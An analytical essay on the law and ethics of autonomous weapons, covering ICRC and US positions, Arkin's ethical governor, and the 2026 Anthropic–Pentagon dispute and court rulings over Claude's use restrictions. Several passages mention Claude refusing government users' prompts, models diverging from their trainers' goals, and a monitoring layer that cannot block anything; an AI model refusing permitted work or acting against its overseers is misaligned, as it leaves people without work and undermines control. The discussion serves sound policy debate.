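The argument depends mainly on the rules on use, especially the duty to choose the weapon that will harm civilians least. A commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do the job as well, with less harm to civilians and no significant extra risk to its operator. But sometimes the autonomous weapon would be the less harmful choice, and a ban would then leave the commander free to use the more harmful one. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) went further and suggested that using an autonomous system might even be a precaution an army ought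 to take, if the system were more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage. However, a 2017 American paper, available on the Department of Defense's website, warned against concluding that states must use "smart" weapons whenever they have them.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to check whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review the weapons the department buys. For certain autonomous weapons, they must do this before development and again before deployment.

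These reviews are a weaker safeguard than they sound, because reviewers consider a weapon's normal, intended use, while the danger to civilians mostly depends on circumstances they cannot know in advance. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves doubted that reviews would hold back autonomous weapons as a class. The 2017 paper also acknowledged that the law of war does not require rigorous testing as such, although Pentagon policy does. An army without such a policy could review a drone with little evidence of how it behaves.

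### Whether any rule requires a person to decide each shot

No treaty explicitly requires a person to decide each shot. *Artificial Intelligence in the military domain*, a 2025 United States submission to the United Nations, starts from the principle that a weapon is legal unless some rule prohibits it, so novelty alone cannot make a weapon illegal. American officials had already pointed out in 2017 that a homing missile has never had to determine whether its target is a military objective, because the person who fires it must do that.

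The ICRC also places the legal duties on people, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, while the United States argued in 2019 that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack at all. The American view makes sense for a ship's gun, which harms nobody if it is switched on when there is no missile in the sky. But if the attack begins only when the gun fires, nobody is making a decision at that moment, so it is unclear when a person makes the judgment that the law requires. The United States answers that a commander makes it beforehand. Both sides therefore examine the decision to activate the weapon, but they disagree about how much the commander must be able to foresee.

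Human Rights Watch also relied on the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that the clause only fills gaps, and that so many treaties now govern weapons that few gaps remain. This reply assumes the point in dispute, because supporters of a new treaty think that existing treaties leave a gap for weapons that choose their own targets.

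Schmitt and Thurnher were confident that people could be held accountable for the use of autonomous weapons. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into an area full of them commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, as does a commander who orders it. Cases without such obvious recklessness are harder, and the American government leaves much about them unresolved even though it considers existing law sufficient. According to its 2017 paper, a malfunction that kills civilians does not violate the law of war, and the law gives no simple answer about how much care an attacker must take.

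### Judgment in the commander's order

American officials think that people who insist on a human "in the loop", and usually picture somebody approving each target, put the judgment in the wrong place. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States distinguished judgment over the use of force from control over a weapon. An operator who reflexively approves whatever the machine recommends has control but exercises little judgment, while a commander who thinks carefully about where and when to release an autonomous weapon may exercise a good deal.

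Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considered an air battle in which the enemy is jamming all communications. A commander authorises the use of force, and a pilot launches a missile that then searches for an aircraft using image recognition. Nobody can override the missile after launch, but the same is true of some radar-guided missiles already in service. Horowitz concluded that an accountable person has made the decision in both cases, and that the new missile just has a more advanced seeker. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives a different account of American policy, in which operators must be able to override a system when necessary, which this missile would not allow.

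To see what the commander has to judge, suppose a brigade expects enemy tanks to cross a desert valley at night but does not know which tanks or exactly when. Its commander orders the launch of six loitering munitions. They may search an area of five kilometres by three between one and four in the morning, and may attack only tracked armoured vehicles. Any munition that has found no target by four must destroy itself over empty ground.

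The United States holds that a commander who orders munitions to attack tanks in a valley, without selecting any particular tank, can still satisfy the three main rules. The order satisfies distinction if the commander means to attack only tanks and the munitions reliably pick them out. It satisfies proportionality if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the value of stopping the tanks. The commander must also take any other feasible precautions, such as first sending a reconnaissance drone over the valley.

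Whether the order is lawful therefore depends on figures the commander needs to know. Suppose that in tests the munition attacked one civilian truck for every 200 it encountered. If four trucks are likely to cross the valley that night, the expected number of mistaken attacks is 4 × 1/200, or 0.02. A commander could reasonably accept that risk to stop a tank assault. But if a market in the next town brings 400 trucks through, the expected number is 2, so a third of the munitions might hit civilians. The same order for the same weapon would then be very hard to defend.

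Schmitt and Thurnher suggested programming a limit on civilian harm into the weapon itself. They thought one civilian death per tank would generally be a reasonable limit in intense fighting. A commander who thought destroying a tank was not worth any civilian deaths at that point in the war, and who could not adjust the limit, would have to leave the weapon unused. Commanders already weigh civilian deaths against military gains without using a number, and a written limit, though uncomfortable to see, at least gives investigators something to examine.

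The main weakness of judging in advance is that the facts can change after launch. A column of refugees might enter the target area, or the two governments might agree a ceasefire. The United States accepts that a strike on an authorised target would be an unintended engagement if a ceasefire had come into force since the authorisation. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last programmed it. In practice, they accept limits on area and time much like those the ICRC proposes. But they would let each commander set the limits, to be judged for reasonableness afterwards, whereas the ICRC wants states to agree on them in a treaty.

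### Arkin's case for robots that obey the law

Arkin, who worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that soldiers break the laws of war partly out of fear or a desire to avenge dead friends, and that robots have neither motive. A robot also has no life to protect, so it can wait until it is more certain about a target. It could hold its fire until somebody shoots at it, or move into the open to "reveal the presence of a combatant", a phrase of Arkin's that Schmitt and Thurnher quoted. Nobody could fairly ask a frightened young soldier at a checkpoint to take the same risks when a car is speeding towards him.

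People make terrible mistakes under pressure, and Schmitt and Thurnher used two cases to argue that a person in the loop is no guarantee against error. In 1988 the computers of the American warship Vincennes correctly showed that an Iranian airliner was climbing, but the crew came to believe it was diving to attack them and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close past two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. Even Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, raised the possibility in 2011 of a weapon that would behave more ethically and cautiously than a human.

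Arkin designed software to make a robot behave in this way, and called it an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It checks each attack that another program proposes before the weapon can fire. Engineers translate the laws of war and the force's own orders into a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. The governor blocks any attack that would break a prohibition or that no obligation calls for. If an attack passes both checks, the software estimates the nearby damage from each available weapon and firing position, and lets the robot fire only if it finds an option that keeps harm to civilians acceptably low.

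The governor can evaluate an attack only from what the robot's sensors and recognition software report. If that software mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle, the attack may pass every check. Proportionality also requires an estimate of military advantage, and Schmitt and Thurnher, who wanted to permit these weapons, doubted that machines would soon be able to make that estimate well by themselves.

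The law also does not require an army to give up its robots readily. Schmitt and Thurnher counted the survival of a weapon system among the factors that determine which precautions are feasible. A commander with few robots might therefore program them to shoot early to protect them, as a nervous soldier would to protect himself.

Arkin wanted armies to use autonomous robots only if they could obey the law better than soldiers do, and only for narrow tasks such as countering snipers or clearing buildings, alongside human troops. He did not claim that such robots already existed, and he supported a moratorium in the meantime. He was also open to a ban if robots proved unable to reduce civilian deaths. This puts him closer to Heyns, who asked states to adopt national moratoria, than to governments that cite the same humanitarian benefits as a reason to avoid new rules.

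American officials made the governments' version of the argument in the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), which lists five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians:

- Munitions can destroy or disable themselves once they have served their purpose.
- Software can search hours of drone video for civilians whom analysts would have missed.
- Planners can predict the damage from a strike more accurately.
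- Weapons can find and hit their targets more precisely.
- Robots can go ahead of troops, who then have less need to shoot back at once in self-defence.

Most of the evidence for these benefits comes from weapons and equipment that do not choose targets. For example, American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam with hundreds of bombs over seven years before a handful of laser-guided ones destroyed it. This is strong evidence for precise weapons, but not for letting weapons select their own targets, because the aircrews already knew which bridge they wanted to hit.

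Opponents of a ban can reply that the technology will improve. The Washington think tank CNAS argued in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of the state of technology today. That is a fair criticism of a permanent ban that rests only on today's error rates. It does not show that armies should use the weapons before the technology improves, and it does not address the dignity argument.

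### Defensive weapons already in service

A rule that a person must decide every shot would outlaw weapons that navies and armies have relied on for decades. The American navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980, recently in the Red Sea to protect its ships from Houthi missiles. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition of autonomous weapons covers such guns. Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. If several missiles are seconds away from a ship, requiring a sailor to approve each shot could lead to the ship's sinking without protecting any civilians. The United States similarly complained in 2025 that requiring "meaningful human control" could prohibit things that many militaries have done for decades.

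The objection defeats a human-decision rule with no exceptions, but few supporters of prohibition want such a rule. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledged in 2013 that Human Rights Watch had not proposed banning supervised systems such as the Patriot air-defence missile. The ICRC would permit weapons that attack missiles, within limits. Reaching Critical Will reported that several delegations at the 2025 talks stressed that a weapon could meet the Geneva definition without being illegal, because the prohibitions would be in a different part of the text.

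The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a human-control rule, argues in *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* that missile defences are not "lethal" autonomous weapons because their targets are not people. This exemption depends on a narrow definition of "lethal". When Singapore proposed in 2025 that the word should mean "designed to kill", many delegations objected to such readings, and Norway warned that they would leave only anti-personnel weapons under discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2*. It is safer to define autonomous weapons broadly and explicitly exempt the defensive ones.

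Two kinds of weapon are harder to exempt. The first is air-defence systems that can attack aircraft with people in them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American warplane, killing three airmen. American officials have said that operator error often causes such accidents and that better training could prevent them. The second is offensive weapons such as the German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases submunitions that search the ground below for armoured vehicles. A rule that exempted only defensive weapons would ban the shell, but the ICRC's proposal might permit it where no civilians were nearby.

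The older systems have a good record, but it is limited evidence about newer ones, because forty years of shooting at missiles over the sea reveal little about how a drone would behave in a street. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) identifies the urgent problem as the use of modern AI in a much wider range of settings than those where the earlier, more bounded weapons operated.

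### Military need and rivals' programmes

Supporters also argue that armies will need these weapons to win. Schmitt and Thurnher cited estimates that a single Predator drone took at least 55 people to operate, and warned that an enemy could cut the radio link to its pilot or act faster than a human could respond. Horowitz considers autonomous weapons increasingly important for a war in the Pacific without reliable communications, and cites the effect of jamming in Ukraine. Brown (2017), in an article also called *Out of the Loop*, like Schmitt and Thurnher's, saw little use in opposing the weapons because they already exist and armies will keep developing them. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that American officials feared a treaty would restrict only the countries that obeyed it. These are serious reasons for a government to want the weapons, but they do not show that using them is lawful.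 The point about cheating applies to every arms treaty, and states still banned blinding lasers, although Schmitt and Thurnher noted that armies gave up little because temporarily dazzling lasers can generally do the same job.

### Which targets supporters would permit

Some supporters of existing law would not rule out any kind of target. Schmitt and Thurnher expected that software would eventually let a weapon recognise and attack a particular person. They would have allowed the use of autonomous weapons against people, even in cities, if the weapons could tell fighters from civilians. The American government has likewise opposed new prohibitions in general, not only those that would affect its missile defences.

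Horowitz is more cautious about people as targets, although he stresses that American policy bans no type of autonomous weapon. He finds it easier to imagine a weapon proving accurate against ships or aircraft than against individuals, and harder still to imagine one judging whether a person is a combatant. He expects an autonomous tank to need close human oversight because it could meet so many situations. In 2026 he told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions to use force into law. Because he regards a commander's authorisation as such a decision, a law that satisfied him might still permit weapons that campaigners want to ban.

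Others would permit autonomous weapons only against objects or for defence. The Future of Life Institute's exemption takes this approach, as does the ICRC's proposal, which adds many more conditions. Supporters of this approach may agree with Horowitz about nearly every weapon at sea and still want a treaty because of what might happen on land.

The positions differ most clearly in the case of a trench full of soldiers with a tank behind it and no civilians within ten kilometres. Schmitt and Thurnher's reasoning would allow a commander to send an autonomous drone to find and attack both the soldiers and the tank, provided that it did not attack anyone who was wounded or surrendering. Horowitz would first want tests showing that the drone could do this, and expects it to be much harder to show for the soldiers than for the tank. The ICRC would allow the drone to attack the tank, within strict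 limits, but not to select any of the soldiers as targets, however well it had done in tests.

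## Why an AI developer says its models are not ready, and the Pentagon's answer

In the case of the trench, Anthropic would not supply Claude today to target either the soldiers or the tank without a human decision, but it might once its models improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Anthropic published it on 26 February, a day before a Pentagon deadline for the company to drop its restrictions on military use.

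### What Amodei accepted and what he refused

Amodei refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to American defence. But he objected to putting today's frontier models in charge of fully autonomous weapons, because he considered the models too unreliable and said they would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also wrote that, without proper oversight, nobody can count on such weapons to show the critical judgment of professional soldiers, and that the guardrails they need do not exist yet.

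Amodei used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is broader. Directive 3000.09 covers a drone that picks its own targets while an operator watches, ready to stop it, even though that operator is not entirely out of the loop. The usage policy that Anthropic applied to the Pentagon used different wording, banning "lethal autonomous warfare", according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit that followed. Neither Amodei's phrase nor the policy's settles whether the Pentagon could use Claude in a supervised drone that selects its own targets.

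The statement contains no error rates and describes no tests. Amodei had explained more in private emails to the Pentagon, writing on 15 January that the restrictions came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not questioning the Pentagon's operational expertise. The court's order lists general weaknesses that neither side disputed. Language models can produce answers that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data. The risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. These are good reasons for caution, but only measurements of machine targeting could show how often Claude would choose the wrong target.

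Amodei's point about judgment resembles the ICRC's argument that the law assigns certain decisions to people. But the ICRC treats that as a permanent requirement, while Amodei wrote only about weapons "without proper oversight". He did not say who should oversee them, whether an officer's decision to launch would be enough, or which guardrails are missing. The guardrails might be technical, such as a boundary outside which the weapon cannot fire, or rules about testing. The Pentagon could fairly reply that Directive 3000.09 already requires a senior review of many autonomous weapons, and that Amodei should have explained what else he wanted.

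### How this differs from a moral objection

Amodei objects to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He wrote that it is incompatible with democratic values, and that some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Better models would make this problem worse, because they could more easily combine scattered records into a picture of somebody's life. But they would remove the main premise of his case against autonomous weapons, which is that the models are not ready.

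Heyns's objection, by contrast, would stand however well the machines performed. Some of Anthropic's supporters in court lean towards that view. The *Amicus Brief (Catholic Theologians)* (2026), which moral theologians filed in support of the company, cites the Holy See's renewed call for a moratorium on developing AI weapons. Anthropic asked for much less. Its usage policy describes the excluded uses as ones for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready".

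Anthropic also had non-technical motives. In January Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" around surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The company also told the court that giving up its restrictions would contradict its deeply held values. The fear of totalitarianism is close to the argument about mass force without soldiers, which becomes stronger as the weapons improve. If that argument is part of Anthropic's reasoning, a more reliable Claude would not be enough to end the company's objection. In the February statement, however, every specific reason Amodei gave against the weapons was about how well they would work and who would check them.

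### What would have to change

The refusal would end only if frontier models became reliable enough to select targets and somebody provided the oversight and the guardrails. Amodei set no standard for any of these, so the Pentagon could not know in advance what would satisfy him. Suppose a model and experienced crews reviewed the same 1,000 recorded scenes, and the model marked civilians as targets twice while the crews did so five times. Amodei might accept this as proof of reliability, or he might ask for trials against an enemy that jammed sensors and disguised its vehicles. He would still have to decide whether the oversight was adequate.

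Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable for this purpose, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted. The offer is the best evidence that his objection was not moral, because someone who thought it wrong for machines to choose whom to kill would be unlikely to offer to help them do it better.

Anthropic also entered a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms while it was arguing with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Claude would have translated a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions and coordinated the drones, but would not have chosen targets or made decisions about weapons. People would have been able to monitor the system and shut it down, according to The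 Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*. The Pentagon did not select the bid.

The proposal was consistent with Amodei's statement, which accepts partly autonomous weapons. It also shows how close to a firing decision Anthropic was willing to go. If a commander tells a swarm to search the wood north of a road and Claude sends it to the wood on the south side, Claude has not chosen a target, but whoever chooses one next will be looking in the wrong place. Reliability therefore matters for the tasks Anthropic offered to do, even if a person who approves each target might catch the mistake.

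### The Pentagon's case for "any lawful use"

The policy behind the deadline dates from 9 January 2026, when the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy memo on artificial intelligence from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. In a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth told officials to put the term "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the term lets the Pentagon use its model for anything the law permits and cannot add limits of its own.

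Hegseth's supporters argue first that the government, not a company, should decide how the country fights. Voters choose the president, who appoints the secretary of war, and Congress can question the secretary and withhold money. Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed the only brief on the government's side in the appeal. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". It would be odd for an aircraft maker to tell the air force which lawful targets it may bomb, even if the maker's judgment were good. A company with worse values than Anthropic's could claim the same right.

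The second argument is that a restriction might fail troops in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could change Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions.

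Vague restrictions make this worry more serious. Suppose a drone swarm is thirty seconds from an American base, and the base's defences use a model whose contract forbids lethal autonomous warfare. The officer on duty should not have to work out whether a supervised automatic mode breaks the contract. Replacing a supplier also takes time. Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude, which suggests how much its staff depended on it.

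The Pentagon denied wanting the weapons Amodei was worried about. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted in NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. He said it was asking only to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. If the department did not want such weapons, Anthropic's restriction would have ruled out little that it wanted to do, and the dispute was over who had the right to impose the restriction. But "human involvement" is a looser standard than requiring a human to decide to fire, and a commander could meet it just by launching a drone that searches for people.

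### How far the fear of a shutdown holds up

The Pentagon's argument about who decides is much stronger than its argument about Anthropic switching Claude off. The restrictions were only contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means and could not directly see how the Pentagon was using the model. Once Claude runs on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot open it, alter it or shut it down. A version for government users records risky prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitoring cannot block anything.

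The other incidents also look less alarming in detail. The real-time call that Michael described was for exceptions to the two restrictions, and the judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had asked to approve operations. Before the break, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation its executive had asked about. The government also cited Claude's refusal of some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

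A narrower risk is that Anthropic, which trains every new version of its model, could make one that refuses tasks the Pentagon needs. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, which should catch frequent refusals but might miss those that occur only in rare circumstances.

This gap in testing supports Amodei's position as well as the Pentagon's. In the memo that justified action against Anthropic, Michael described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box". If the Pentagon's testers cannot rule out that a model will refuse an order in an unusual situation, they also cannot rule out that it will fire on the wrong people. By the end of the case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. The concession weakens the government's argument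 for singling out Anthropic, but also means that Michael's warning applies to whichever model replaced Claude.

### A promise that can expire

People who want a ban are dissatisfied with Anthropic for a different reason. Its refusal depends on the models being unreliable, so it will end if they become reliable, and models change fast. Anthropic announced a new one, Mythos, less than six weeks after Amodei wrote about what "today's technology" could do. The company would have to reassess each release and could reach a different answer each time. In October it still maintained in court that Claude was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare.

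Anthropic would also be judging its own product, under financial pressure. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's claim that its exclusion from military work has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation before a planned stock market listing. That it has kept to its position despite these losses is good evidence of sincerity, but does not guarantee that a later chief executive, or the same one after a few bad years, would set the standard as high. A treaty or a statute would bind all developers and would stay in force when one of them published better test results.

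A developer has a reasonable defence for making a promise that can expire. If a machine someday killed fewer civilians than soldiers did in the same situations, a developer that still refused to supply it would need a reason other than safety. Arkin's support for a moratorium rested on much the same view. Supporters of the dignity argument have such a reason, and so do those who fear what a government could do with a reliable robot army. Under its February statement, Anthropic would no longer side with either group once the models were good enough.

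### From negotiation to blacklisting

Until late 2025, the Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a problem. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans was in force throughout.

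The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, during talks about making Claude available on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, when officials asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contracts from December until early March.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national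 defence. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal notice arrived on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat.

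### What the two courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin heard the San Francisco case and ruled in Anthropic's favour at an early stage on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Anthropic filed the other case directly with the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

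The final rulings came a month apart:

| | Lin, San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A Pentagon procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | None after delivery | It shapes each new version through training |
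| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | The government had to give it beforehand | Notice afterwards was enough, given the urgency |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had no lawful basis for the designation. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Much of her reasoning was that the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. Officials had threatened to treat Claude as essential, kept negotiating after the designation, and then discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. She accepted that the Pentagon is free to buy AI from whomever it likes.

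Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in Washington, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They read the 2018 law as covering a supplier with good intentions, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to the point that Anthropic has no switch for turning Claude off, they said the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber" and will need new versions trained by the company. They also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

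The two rulings can both be right about the law, because the 2010 definition requires an adversary and the 2018 definition does not. The majority in Washington said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the older law. The rulings are harder to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked both Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and its "sanctimonious rhetoric", so each court had some evidence for its view. But the refusal explains only why the Pentagon would buy another model, not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

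Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by the company, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means something deliberately subversive and deceptive. A supplier that openly writes a restriction into its contract does not do that. She warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat itself. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

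Her reading fits the purpose of the law better. Every software company changes how its product behaves from one version to the next. If doing so openly and without ill will can count as manipulation, the definition excludes very few suppliers, and whether the law applies to one depends almost entirely on the secretary's view of the risk. The majority answered that the president and the secretary should be the ones to balance such risks. That is a good reason for judges to respect a secretary's choice of supplier, but a weaker reason to read the statute so broadly.

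On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the government should have heard the company before acting (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It says that Hegseth skipped the required notice by asserting urgency in a single sentence, and that the majority wrongly treated this as a harmless error. It also objects that the majority found no evidence of retaliation despite Hegseth's own words about Anthropic's ideology. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree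 to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The Pentagon had announced in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

The courts decided what counts as a supply chain risk, whether the government had punished speech and whether it had given fair notice. No judge ruled on whether frontier models are ready to select and attack targets. Lin recorded Anthropic's belief that autonomous warfare was beyond Claude's abilities, but she did not have to decide whether that was correct. The majority in Washington left it to the government to weigh the risks. A final ruling for either side would therefore not show whether Claude is fit for autonomous warfare.

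### Terms for other developers

Hegseth's memo applies to every AI supplier, so OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI face the same demand for "any lawful use" in new contracts. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI is Anthropic's rival and was taking over its business. In the wider dispute, some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

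The test for a developer's terms is whether they would still restrict the Pentagon if it had a lawful plan to use a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic's term would, because it prohibits the use itself, but a clause that permits any lawful use would not. Adding a promise to obey the law of war and Directive 3000.09 to such a clause would change little, because the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and the Pentagon decides what the directive's standard of human judgment means in a given case.

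Developers differed in how much they were willing to do in the drone-swarm contest. OpenAI's technology was only to translate commanders' spoken orders into instructions for the drones, and not to operate the swarm, integrate weapons or handle targeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Anthropic had sought a broader role, in which Claude would also have coordinated the drones. Google's proposal succeeded, but after an internal ethics review the company told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). xAI and SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, also entered, and xAI is working on the whole project, according to The Decoder.

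Limits like these apply to only one piece of work. OpenAI can decline to handle targeting in this contest, but a contract that allows any lawful use would let the Pentagon put the same model to other lawful uses. Google could withdraw because it had only entered a competition. It would have much less freedom to do so once soldiers relied on its model, as they relied on Anthropic's when Hegseth set his deadline.

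## How reliable target selection by machine is, and how it could be tested

Armies do not publish how often their autonomous weapons select the wrong target. The public evidence comes mostly from laboratory tests of software that does part of the target selection.

A weapon that selected lawful targets by itself would have to do up to three things. Recognising an object, such as a tank, is the easiest. It is harder to judge a person's status, which means telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. Weighing proportionality is the hardest. Researchers have often tested how well software recognises vehicles. They have hardly tested how well it judges a person's status, and they have tested proportionality only with written questions and simulated crises.

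### Recognising an object

Image-recognition software does well on clear pictures that resemble its training data, and much worse when something partly covers the target. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. They scored it by mean average precision, which measures how well software finds, locates and identifies each vehicle on a scale from 0 to 100. The detector scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on vehicles under branches, netting or military sheeting. These scores are not percentages of correct answers, so they can't be converted directly into a weapon's error rate.

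Most of the pictures were close-ups from ground level, so the vehicles were easy to find. The hard part was telling apart similar types, such as Germany's Leopard 2 and Russia's T-90. An army whose software confused those two might destroy its own tank. Because all 15 types were military, the test did not measure how often the software would mistake a bus for a tank.

Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures. This raised the score on vehicles with real camouflage to 69.9, a little under half of the way back to 86.6.

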